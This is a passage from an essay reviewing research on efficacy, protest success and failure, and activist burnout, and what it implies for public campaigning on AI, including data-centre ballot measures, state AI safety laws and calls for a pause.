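*Longitudinal relations between belief in climate change and environmental efficacy* (Mala, 2023) compared answers from 2016 and 2017 in a New Zealand panel of 13,918 people. Participants rated how far they agreed that climate change is real and that humans cause it. They also rated two statements about efficacy, one that they could make a positive difference to environmental problems by taking personal action and the other that they could make a difference to the state of the environment.

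People who were surer in 2016 that climate change is real tended to agree more with the statement about personal action in 2017, even after allowing for their earlier answers. A difference of one standard deviation in belief went with a difference of 0.08 in efficacy a year later. In the other direction, the figure was 0.03. The second efficacy statement did not reliably predict either belief a year later, and neither statement predicted belief that humans cause climate change. (The thesis describes the path from efficacy to belief as the stronger one, but its coefficients point the other way.)

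This result is relevant to the stronger claim that people who feel powerless stop taking a danger seriously. If they protected themselves by denying climate change, low efficacy should have predicted a clear loss of belief. The effect was tiny (0.03), and even that may overstate it, because Mala's analysis mixes differences between people with changes within them. But people can believe that climate change is real without worrying about it, and the analysis did not include their behavior.

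An incidental result is more encouraging for campaigners, because it suggests that feeling powerless is not a fixed part of someone's character. People's answers about efficacy were much less stable than their beliefs about climate change. The 2016 answers predicted the 2017 answers with coefficients of 0.32 and 0.40 for efficacy, compared with 0.61 and 0.65 for belief. Some of the instability in the efficacy answers is probably noise.

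*When the Smoke Will Not Clear* (2025) comes closer to testing the claim. It followed 871 people through February, May and August 2020, just after Australia's Black Summer bushfires, and separated changes within each person from differences between people. The researchers expected people who despaired of politicians acting on climate change to become stressed and worn out, and so lose their commitment to collective action.

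People who generally despaired more differed from others in how much they engaged in collective action. But when a person's despair rose, there was little sign that this lowered their intention to act three months later. Instead, the results suggested that despair followed from collective action and from poor well-being. A woman who joins a march after the fires and then watches her government approve a coal mine may well despair because she is involved.

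If that is right, a poll showing that many AI activists feel hopeless would not mean they were about to give up. But there are reasons for caution. Australia's first COVID-19 lockdown began between the first and second surveys, making marches impossible and giving people other things to think about. Six months is also a short time in which to burn out, and a sample of 871 people may be too small to reveal a small effect within individuals.

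Political scientists have also found that action changes efficacy. Steven Finkel's 1985 analysis of an American panel from the 1970s found that voting and campaigning increased people's external efficacy but had little effect on their internal efficacy. Ellen Quintelier and Marc Hooghe later followed Belgian teenagers and found that taking part in politics affected their political attitudes more than the reverse. Some of the correlation of 0.34 between efficacy and collective action must therefore come from action changing belief. If Omar joins a campaign because a friend takes him to a meeting, he may become confident only afterwards.

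### Experiments that raise efficacy

Experimenters can get around these problems by choosing at random which people to make feel more influential. *A fight against all odds* (Dono, Ayanian and Tausch, 2025) did this in two experiments with 443 UK residents in total. Participants read invented news articles that presented climate protests as either effective or ineffective, and the risk of police or legal action against protesters as either high or low.

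The articles changed people's beliefs about the power of protest, but neither experiment found that they directly changed people's intentions to protest. Telling people that protest works may still motivate them, because the experiments could easily have missed a small effect. If each had about 220 participants, an effect had to be at least 0.38 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, and much larger studies have found effects smaller than that.

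Dono and colleagues did find indirect effects on lawful protest. In the first experiment, people who read that protest works thought their contribution was more valuable, and those who valued their contribution more were keener to take part. In the second, the indirect effect was through the belief that taking part would strengthen the movement. An indirect effect can exist without an overall effect if something else cancels it out. For example, an article about effective protests might raise a student's willingness by two points by making her feel useful, and lower it by two by making her feel that others are already handling it. But the researchers randomized only the articles, so the link between these beliefs and willingness to protest is still a correlation.

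In a much larger study, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to no exercise. For each of 12 actions, including driving less, donating and volunteering, people then rated how much more or less they intended to do it and how much it would help if many people did it.

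Thirteen of the 17 exercises made people think these actions would have more impact, but only six increased their intentions to act. Quizzes and texts about how much each action cuts emissions, and feedback on people's own carbon footprints, made the actions seem more effective but did not make people more willing to take them. In the exercise that increased intentions most, people imagined themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented. This made them angrier and more afraid, but did not change how much impact they thought the actions would have.

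The free-rider problem may explain why the impact ratings mattered so little. The question was about what would happen if *many people* acted. A man can accept that ten million people driving less would help a lot and still see no reason to leave his own car at home. He might react the same way if he learned that ten million letters would change AI policy.

Confidence in one's own abilities was more closely linked to intentions. The two exercises that raised self-efficacy the most, writing a letter to a child to read in the future and listing the personal benefits of acting, also increased intentions. Choosing an action and planning how to carry it out, including what might get in the way, increased them as well. One version of the planning exercise was about collective actions, so it would be easy to adapt to AI. Someone could decide which official to phone, when to call, and what to say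 if the official's assistant asks a difficult question. But these exercises also changed other feelings, so self-efficacy may not be why they worked.

### The largest test

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. A megastudy is a single large experiment that compares many approaches on the same outcomes. Public advocacy included sharing a video and committing to join a march. Political advocacy included signing a petition and writing to a representative, while financial advocacy meant donating or promising to leave banks that fund fossil fuels. The table gives the change from the control group for six of the messages, in points out of 100:

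| Message | Public | Political | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action works and feels good | +9.7 | +6.2 | +5.7 |
| America's sacred nature must stay pure | +7.6 | +5.3 | +6.3 |
| Climate change is dangerous and unjust, but action can help | +6.3 | +4.3 | +4.1 |
| More and more Americans are angry about inaction | +6.2 | +4.1 | +3.4 (may be chance) |
| Individual actions lead to wider change | +5.0 | +2.3 (may be chance) | +2.7 (may be chance) |
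| Americans share responsibility for past emissions | +1.6 (may be chance) | −0.1 (may be chance) | +1.7 (may be chance) |

The collective action message was the most effective at increasing public and political advocacy, though it did not reliably outperform the sacred nature message. It was also the most effective among Democrats on both measures. Most messages had little effect on Republicans, but the sacred nature message increased their financial advocacy by about seven points.

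The winning message covered more than efficacy. It told people that 80% of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly action and that most people underestimate this. It also said that the Sunrise Movement, a youth campaign, had helped advance climate policies through the Inflation Reduction Act. Participants then wrote about a real or imagined time when climate action had given them a warm feeling or a friendship.

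The format may also have helped. The researchers asked people whether sharing a video, donating and marching are effective, and those who answered no saw a correction such as "Wrong!" A few minutes later, participants could share a video, donate and commit to marching. Some may have agreed because they had just learned which answer the researchers wanted.

The supplement to the megastudy, by Goldwert and Vlasceanu, describes a further experiment with 1,986 people that split the message into its parts. One group read only that climate action works, another read only about its emotional rewards, and two groups got both, with or without a writing task:

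| Message | Intention to join a march, change in points | Intention to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Action works | +2.0 (may be chance) | +4.3 |
| Action feels good | +1.6 (may be chance) | +2.2 (may be chance) |
| Both | +8.5 | +7.7 |
| Both, with writing | +7.3 | +7.0 |

Telling people that action works did little to increase their willingness to march unless they were also told that marching would feel good. Together, the two messages increased willingness by more than the sum of their separate effects, though the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps believing that an action works makes it seem worthwhile, while the promise of company motivates people to go. Leaving a bank is a private decision, which may be why telling people that action works was enough to slightly increase their intention to do it.

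Goldwert and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a separate statistical analysis that efficacy beliefs were the main reason the full message worked. They checked whether people with stronger efficacy beliefs after the message also did more. This approach has the same weakness as the indirect effects in the British experiments, because people already inclined to act may have been readier to accept good news about action.

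### From intentions to letters, and from minutes to weeks

In the megastudy's control group, 65% committed to attending a climate march, which would mean about 170 million marchers if the same share of all American adults attended. Only 22% signed up for a newsletter and 16% shared a video, although both are far easier than marching. People evidently promise more action than they take, as they also did when Battiston and colleagues asked about petitions on AI and automation.

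Two of the megastudy's outcomes required action. Participants could write a letter that the researchers delivered to their representative, and they could donate real money to an environmental organisation. The message that increased letter writing most described protecting the environment as patriotic. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which increased the share of people who wrote from 41% to about 47%. The message about sacred nature did best for donations. Neither of these messages was mainly about efficacy, even though efficacy messages did best on the combined scores, so the results for the most demanding behaviours differed from the overall results.

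Uneven dropout also makes the results less certain. According to Goldwert and Vlasceanu, about 39% of people in the control group did not complete the outcome measures, compared with about 27% of those who saw the message about collective action. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than the message they saw. The supplement gives the range of possible effects under the least and most favourable assumptions about who dropped out. For public advocacy, the range is 1 to 15 points, so the message probably helped. For political advocacy, it is −5 to +12 points, which includes zero.

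The researchers contacted participants again two weeks later and found no lasting differences between the groups. Only 8,161 people responded, about a quarter of the original sample. Based on earlier research, the researchers expected 7% to 53% of an effect to survive, which gave them a 6% to 62% chance of detecting what remained of even the strongest effect. They would have needed about 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting half of that effect, and a typical group had 457.

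A subtler problem is that the follow-up models adjust for people's scores straight after the message, which already include its effect. Suppose a message raised someone's score by ten points on the first day, and her score was still ten points higher two weeks later. The models could attribute her later score entirely to her earlier one and find no effect of the message. The follow-up therefore can't show whether the effects lasted or disappeared.

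In the study by Battiston and colleagues, politicians' statements no longer affected policy views after about two months, so it would be unwise to assume that the effects of efficacy messages last longer. A single message also poorly reproduces how people come to feel influential. A member of a tenants' association, for example, hears every month from people she trusts about a repair the group has won. None of these experiments tested repeated messages from a trusted source.

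### Whether hope breeds complacency

Campaigners sometimes worry that good news will make people relax. If protests are already working, someone might reason, there are enough protesters. The worry has some basis in theory. Suppose that one woman's help raises the odds of a local campaign succeeding by 22%, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. How much she adds to the chance itself depends on how well the campaign is doing without her:

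| Chance of success without her | Chance with her | What she adds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0% | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| 95% | 95.9% | 0.9 points |

A person's help matters most when a campaign could go either way, and about equally little when it is nearly hopeless or nearly certain to win. Hopeful news should therefore encourage people who think they are losing, but could discourage people who think they have almost won. Most people who feel powerless over AI presumably think they are losing, so more hope would make their effort seem more worthwhile.

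In exploratory analyses of the British experiments, Dono and colleagues found that articles about effective protests could weaken people's sense of moral obligation to take part, which hints at complacency. The effect was smaller among people who identified strongly with the movement. News of a victory may encourage committed activists to continue but make sympathetic bystanders feel they can stay home.

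Overall, the megastudy did not find that hope made people complacent. One of its messages included stories in which other people solve environmental problems, such as an inventor who captures carbon dioxide from factory chimneys and governments that save the ozone layer. If hope made people complacent, these stories should have done so, yet the message increased public advocacy by 6.0 points and political advocacy by 4.5. The message also included stories designed to make people angry, such as one about a company hiding a report on the damage it had done, so the result does not show what hope does by itself. The anger may have kept people from relaxing.

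The study of confidence in government is also evidence against the idea that trust makes people complacent, because people with more faith in government were more engaged. The trusting citizens William Gamson described, who stay at home because they expect officials to do the right thing, may exist but not be typical. This may not hold for AI, though, because climate campaigners have spent decades explaining that governments act only under pressure, and people who trust regulators to handle AI may not have heard that argument.

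### Which kind of influence matters most

Collective efficacy has the best support of the different kinds of efficacy. It correlates moderately with action across many studies, and the most successful message in the largest experiment included the point that groups like the participants' own had won before. But that message included much else, and it worked better when people also expected to enjoy taking part.

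Confidence in a group may give people a reason to join only if they also have participative efficacy, the belief that their own contribution would matter. The British experiments suggest this, and it would explain why people could come to believe that an action would help a great deal if many others took it, without becoming more willing to take it themselves. A campaign could test this by telling some volunteers that 10,000 people have written to the senate about AI and others that their own district has sent only four letters. The second message makes the campaign look weaker but makes each letter seem more valuable.

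Confidence in government is the strongest predictor in one analysis, but no experiment described here has raised that confidence and then measured what people did. The evidence for response efficacy, the belief that an action will work, is weaker for individual actions. People can learn that an action has a large effect and still not plan to take it.

Self-efficacy is probably the easiest to increase, since a template letter and a list of phone numbers make it simpler to act. But *Efficacy, Action and Support for Reducing Climate Change Risks* reviews climate change research that found little or no connection between how easy people think an action is and how much they think it would help. Someone who finds it easier to write to a senator about AI may therefore be no less sure than before that the senator will ignore the letter.

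To persuade people who feel powerless that they can have influence, a campaign would need an example of public pressure changing what a government or company did about AI. Climate campaigners can point to the Inflation Reduction Act, but Congress cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits in 2025, so the example now also shows that a victory can be undone.

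## What happens after people act, and what they have achieved on AI

Opponents of data centres won dozens of local votes in 2026, while people campaigning for a pause in AI development have not yet secured one. Such results may determine whether campaigners carry on. Strictly speaking, only people who once hoped that action would work can become disillusioned, so the best evidence on disillusionment comes from people who acted, or at least took sides, and lost.

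### Anger and pride

In Germany, a new centre-left government abolished the university tuition fees that students had protested against. A court then ruled that such fees were constitutional, which was a defeat for the students because a later government could bring them back. Tausch and Becker (2013), in *Emotional reactions to success and failure of collective action*, surveyed students before and after these events.

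Students who were angrier about the ruling were more willing to protest in future, even after the researchers allowed for the students' initial willingness. Students who were prouder of the abolition of the fees were more confident that the movement could win, and confident students were in turn more willing to act. The angriest students tended to be those who identified most with the movement and had been most confident of success, so they should have been the first to give up if dashed hopes usually had that effect.

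The study may have missed the students who did give up. Of the 189 students who agreed to take a second survey, only 98 completed it. Those who didn't had given similar answers to the others in the first survey, but that was before the ruling. A student who concluded from the ruling that protest was useless had little reason to fill in another questionnaire about protest. The defeat was also mild, since the fees were already gone.

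Becker and Tausch describe an experiment with 101 students that helps show what anger does. Some students shouted a hostile message to their state government and blew a whistle, supposedly for a recording that the government would receive. Others did the same against a city council over a waste site, read about past protests, or did none of these. Students who shouted felt better about themselves whoever the target was. But only those who shouted at the state government became angrier with it, and this anger, rather than the good feeling, accounted for their greater willingness to protest against it again.

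Anger about AI may therefore be a better sign of future activism than contentment. But the students knew exactly whom to be angry with, and someone angry about "AI" in general may not.

### After a decisive defeat

Opponents of same-sex marriage in Australia lost more completely. In 2017 the government held a national postal vote on whether to legalise it, and the public voted in favour. Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity and Engagement*, studied 420 supporters and 419 opponents. The surveys took place four weeks before the result and on the day itself, with another for opponents six weeks later, according to Thomas, Louis and McGarty, in *What Happens When Opponents or Supporters Experience a Failure?*

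The defeated opponents fell into four groups. "Resigned acceptors" were the least inclined to act again. Moderates pulled back somewhat but kept some commitment to the cause. A third group meant to carry on as before, and "innovators" were ready to try new methods, including radical ones. People's anger, confidence in their side and attachment to it before the result helped predict which group they ended up in.

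Only the resigned acceptors look disillusioned, and some of them may not have been. A person who loses a fair vote can stop campaigning because they accept the country's decision, without concluding that voting is useless.

The winners remained much more alike, but they had begun to identify less with their movement. That makes sense when the work is finished, but it could be a problem after a victory on AI. Officials would have to enforce a safety law for years, and companies would keep lobbying them after most of the law's supporters had stopped campaigning.

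The four groups roughly match the responses described in *The Volatility of Collective Action* (Louis, Thomas and colleagues, 2020). After a failure, people may quit, try something new, or become more convinced that they are right and work harder. A theory that allows for all of these can fit almost any result, so its value depends on whether it can predict who will respond in which way.

*Failure Leads Protest Movements to Support More Radical Tactics* (Louis, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues, 2022) combined nine experiments with 1,663 people. Each participant imagined having joined a protest that had either succeeded or failed, using either conventional or radical methods. The causes included gas drilling, immigration and both sides of the abortion debate, according to PsyPost's *New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters*. People who read that their protest had failed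 were more likely to distance themselves from the movement, especially if they had imagined using radical methods, but they were also more likely to endorse radical methods. Because the protests were imagined, participants had not given up time or friendships for them, as real protesters might.

Reactions may also depend on whether people were already active. In *When social movements fail or succeed*, Carvacho, González and colleagues (2023) gave 368 Chilean students who identified with their country's student movement a made-up report about it. The report described success in winning public support and education spending, described failure, or was neutral. On average, it made no reliable difference to students' willingness to join ordinary protests. But after reading about failure, students who already took part in the movement became more willing, while those who only sympathised became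 less willing.

For ordinary protests, this contrast could be due to chance. The evidence was somewhat stronger for radical actions such as confronting the police, but a second experiment with an invented environmental group did not reproduce the pattern. If the contrast is real, it matters for AI because nearly everyone who worries about AI is a sympathiser, not an activist. News that a safety bill has failed might motivate a few hundred campaigners but discourage millions of sympathisers.

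### Repeated failure in a simulation

No experiment can follow a movement through years of defeats. Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*, used a computer simulation instead. They started with 1,000 simulated protesters, all active and using conventional methods. In each round, the authorities announce that the protest has succeeded or failed. Protesters may reinterpret a failure as a success, for example because it helped to build the movement, and may be persuaded by others who see it that way. They then become more or less attached to the movement, decide whether to act again, and choose their methods. The researchers took the size of these changes from the nine experiments and ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds:

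| | Responsive authorities | Unresponsive authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the authorities announce a failure | 20% | 80% |
| Reinterpreting a failure as a success | Easy | Hard |
| Active, using conventional methods | 14% | 14% |
| Active, switching between methods | 31% | Few |
| Inactive, favouring conventional methods | 48% | Few |
| Inactive, favouring radical methods | Few | 79% |

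Even when authorities are responsive, about half of the protesters end up inactive, so inactivity does not necessarily mean that people have been defeated. When authorities are unresponsive, most people do nothing, but they would use radical methods if they acted.

The two scenarios differ both in how often protests fail and in how people interpret failure. In other runs, which separated these two factors, mass withdrawal did not occur when protesters could easily see failures as partial successes. Seeing failures this way helps a movement survive, but it could also keep people loyal to methods that don't work.

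The simulation extends people's reactions to one imagined defeat over thousands of rounds, so its percentages are not forecasts. It also makes the chance of success the same whatever the protesters do, so ΔP, the measure used in the helplessness experiments, is zero in both scenarios. The protesters in the first scenario are luckier than those in the second, but no more influential. Real campaigners might notice that their efforts made no difference, or adopt methods that did.

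Radical tactics may make a movement less effective. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which actions such as blocking traffic or damaging property lowered support for a cause, because people identified less with the protesters. Extreme tactics attract publicity, but most of the public already supports AI safety rules, so AI campaigners have more to lose from alienating people than campaigners for an unpopular cause do.

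### Burnout

Activists can also stop because they are exhausted. Researchers define activist burnout as having to cut back or stop, at least for a time, because of the accumulated stress of activism. This definition is broad enough to include both someone who skips meetings for a month and someone who never returns. *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* (Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka, 2025) cites an estimate that burnout affects 50% to 60% of activists.

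Lord and colleagues interviewed five members of climate movements in Austria who had burned out. Lilly, an activist for 20 years, linked her burnout to a feeling of powerlessness: "Nobody listens to you, people make fun of you." Several also complained that too few people shared the work, and one pointed out that if a group stays at 20 members, its workload never falls.

Burnout can get worse as people leave, because those who stay have to take on their work. A group could collapse this way even if its members all still believed in the cause. If 20 volunteers share 200 hours of work a month, each does 10 hours. If five burn out, the other 15 must each do more than 13 hours, and if that drives out three more, the remaining 12 must each do nearly 17.

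If burnout were the main reason people leave, those who left should mention it more often than those who stayed. Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?*, found the reverse. In 2022 they interviewed 18 young Californians who were active in climate groups and 17 who had stopped:

| What they mentioned | Stayed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout or overwork, as an obstacle | 78% | 53% |
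| Disagreement with the group's mission, as an obstacle | 17% | 53% |
| Belief that people can make a difference together, as a reason to stay | 56% | 59% |
| Training from other members, as a reason to stay | 56% | 12% |
| Anger at injustice, as a reason to stay | 50% | 18% |
| Hope, as a reason to stay | 44% | 18% |
| Anxiety about the climate, as a reason to stay | 33% | 71% |

People who stay longer have more time to burn out, which may explain the result in the first row. Disagreement with the mission separates the two groups better. Someone who leaves for that reason may be disillusioned with one organisation and still believe in the cause.

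Castiglione and colleagues conclude from several analyses that collective efficacy helps people stay involved. The simple counts offer little support for this, since about the same share of those who stayed and those who left mentioned a general belief in acting together. Anger and hope were more common among those who stayed, and anxiety among those who left. But the study compared 61 reasons and obstacles among 35 people, so a few large differences would appear by chance. Those who had left were also describing their motives from memory.

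*Burnout among disability activists in England* surveyed 134 disabled activists and found that they were significantly more exhausted than disengaged, although the two were strongly correlated (0.83). This supports the distinction between exhaustion and loss of interest. Exhausted activists need more helpers or a rest, and telling them how much influence they have might not help.

### Votes on data centres

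Whether people lose hope also depends on whether they ever win. Americans who felt powerless over AI in 2026 were often wrong about local politics. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres in 13 states that year. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November and chose tighter control in 46. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a CNBC count showing that 41 of these measures were on the ballot on election day, across ten states.

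Small and rural communities adopted dozens of proposals to pause, limit or ban data centre construction, mostly by wide margins, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities*. In *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*, Gearino (2026) describes Ohio as the centre of the movement. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that voters were angry about utility bills and pollution, and that Black environmental organisers had been fighting data centres for years. Fox Business' *Voters reject data center expansion across US* adds that people wanted local control and worried about how fast AI infrastructure was spreading.

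Voters made these decisions themselves, so the public's part is easy to show. But the figure of 46 out of 47 overstates their power, because residents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win, and the count leaves out every town where a company built a data centre without a vote.

City councils have acted too. The council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its ban on new applications until June 2027. Boise's mayor proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" three days after the election, and the council approved it the following week. The timing suggests the election had some influence, though the mayor may have planned the moratorium earlier. The city also gave up little, since nobody had applied to build one there.

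Memphis is a better example of how much a few people can matter. The council rejected an 18-month pause in a 6–6 tie and later passed a 135-day pause 7–5. If one of the seven had switched, the second vote would also have tied, so a resident who changed one council member's mind could have changed the result. That is almost never true of a letter to Congress. This happened on 20 October, before the election, so the national ballot results can't have caused it.

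Local victories may still do little about AI as a whole. Suppose a company needs one site for a data centre, and every town has a 90% chance of refusing it, regardless of what the others do. If the company approaches 20 towns, there is only a 12% chance that all of them refuse. The refusals would cost it time and money, but it would probably still build the data centre. Most of these voters wanted to protect their bills, water or quiet, and they may have got what they wanted even if the data centre was built elsewhere. Someone who fears losing control of advanced AI would have gained much less.

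Winning could also change how people feel about their influence. In *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War*, Lansing (2026) writes that communities fighting data centres are "consistently made to feel powerless" and describes the results as a source of hope. Researchers could test this by surveying residents of towns that voted and similar towns that did not. They should ask about influence over data centres and over AI in general, because someone who has helped stop a data centre may feel no more able to influence what AI models can do.

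### State laws, elections and calls for a pause

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Legislators and advocacy groups did most of the visible work to pass them, and AI companies lobbied for and against particular bills. The laws are in line with what most Americans tell pollsters they want, but that doesn't show that public opinion produced them.

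California's experience suggests that popular support is not enough to get a strict AI bill signed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. Americans strongly favoured rules on AI in both years, so the different outcomes probably had more to do with what the bills contained and who opposed them. Public support may still have mattered by making it easier for legislators to try again. Testing this would require interviewing legislators, or comparing states where the public was equally worried but only some had active campaigns.

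The results of the November 2026 elections are even harder to interpret. Lansing reports mixed results for candidates funded by the AI company Anthropic. Some won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote both of the Californian bills and will represent San Francisco in Congress. His voters may have chosen him because of housing or Donald Trump. Funding from an AI company also makes it hard to count a candidate's win as a victory for the public over the industry.

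Voters can send a clear message about AI only if the parties disagree about it. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a November 2023 survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found some basis for such a disagreement. Americans who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to have voted for Trump in 2020 than those who thought it would improve workers' skills. In Canada, people who expected AI to replace workers leaned towards the left-wing New Democratic Party. These results suggest that either the left or the right could take up worry about jobs. Until one does, voters who want slower AI development may have to work out each candidate's position themselves.

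Calls for a pause have produced the fewest measurable results. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Protesters have since made similar demands outside the offices of AI companies. The letter drew wider attention to the dangers of AI and may have helped later campaigns for regulation, but nobody can say how much would have happened without it.

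The federal government has resisted slowing AI development. It has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before their release, but The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to share information about it. Secrecy may be justified for some tests, such as those on how to make weapons. But citizens who don't know what the government tests for, or what happens when a model fails, will find it hard to object to a decision and can't tell whether their objections had any effect.

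### Why a permit is easier to influence

These cases differ less in how much people care than in how the decisions are made:

| Decision | Who makes it? | Is there a known date? | Can the public's part be shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local ballot on data centres | Residents | Yes | Yes, if the result is binding |
| Council vote on data centres | A few named people | Usually | Often, from votes and hearings |
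| State AI law | Legislators and a governor | Partly | Only in part |
| Congressional election | Voters, on many issues at once | Yes | Hardly, for AI alone |
| Pace of advanced AI development | Several companies, investors and governments | No | Not so far |

A man who opposes a data centre can find out which council will decide, when it meets and how each member voted last time. He can bring his neighbours, and he will know that evening whether they won. Each voter is also more likely to be decisive because there are fewer of them, which raises p in Riker and Ordeshook's formula.

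People who want companies to develop advanced AI more slowly have no meeting to attend where the pace will be decided. A chief executive may tell them that rivals would overtake the company, a senator may say that the president opposes new rules, and the president may say that China would benefit. All three may be right. Because there is no final vote on the pace of AI, people who want it slowed can never be sure they have lost, and they have no victory to point to.

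An ordinary person who feels powerless over the pace of AI development is probably close to right at present. The public as a whole may still have influence. Companies may avoid risky releases because they expect voters to respond by demanding stricter laws, and this caution would not appear in any record of votes.

The difference is also partly legal. A legislature could require companies to apply for permission before training their most powerful systems, with a named official, a public hearing and a deadline for each application. This would give the decision some of the features that make a building permit easy to contest. But the decision would still be more technical, and companies could move the training to another country.

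### Participation without power

Governments can also hold citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear from experts, discuss an issue for several days and make recommendations. Taking part could raise people's internal efficacy by showing them that they can understand a technical subject. Their external efficacy should depend more on what officials do with the recommendations.

If officials ignore an assembly, its participants could become more confident in their own abilities but less confident in the government. Bandura's scheme suggests that such people would protest instead of giving up. A survey on the last day of an assembly could not test this, because participants would be at their most enthusiastic and the government would not yet have replied. Organisers would need to invite people at random from a pool of volunteers, then survey both those invited and those not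 invited, before the assembly and a year after the official response.

Even if assemblies had large effects on participants, few people would take part. It would take about 26,000 assemblies of 100 members each to include 1% of American adults. To affect everyone else's sense of influence, an assembly would have to become well known and visibly change a decision.

One exercise on AI led to a small change in a company's rules for its models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models. Anthropic chose the topic and decided which of the participants' ideas to use.

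Weaker forms of participation are common in the literature. *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* (Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues, 2024) closely examined 121 articles drawn from 3,533 search results. With few exceptions, the writers of these articles did not challenge the authority of experts, and focused on the process of taking part rather than on influence. Some counted satisfied users of public services as participants. In one project in the Swiss city of St Gallen, researchers argued that people communicate their needs to the city through sensors when they drive down a lit road or throw away rubbish, though people would not know they were participating in this way and so could not become disillusioned by it.

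The review covers articles up to 2022, mostly about public services rather than the most advanced AI, and it did not measure how participants felt. It still suggests that an invitation to "have a say on AI" may give people very little influence.

A serious objection to using participation as a cure for powerlessness is that it can disillusion people who previously expected nothing from politics. If a government persuades them to spend three weekends on recommendations and then ignores the results, it has raised their hopes and then given them good reason to give up. France did something close to this on climate change. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 randomly selected citizens "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them. At their last session in 2021, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

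Token participation may discourage people even when nobody breaks a promise. In the second Chilean experiment, Carvacho and colleagues asked a random half of 169 students to record a short slogan for a campaign against air pollution. A week later, those who had recorded it were slightly less willing to take part in future action than those who had only heard about the campaign. This was true whether they learned that the campaign had succeeded or failed. The students who recorded the slogan may have felt they had done enough, or that reading out a slogan from a bowl of identical slips of paper was pointless.

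But the German and Australian studies suggest that many people who lose a real fight carry on, and some become more determined. A campaigner who loses a council vote by 7–5 learns that two more votes would have won it, while a participant whose report gets no response from a ministry learns nothing about how to do better. Organisers could reduce this risk by telling people at the start what officials must do with their recommendations, which may be only to read them. People could then decide whether taking part is worth three weekends.
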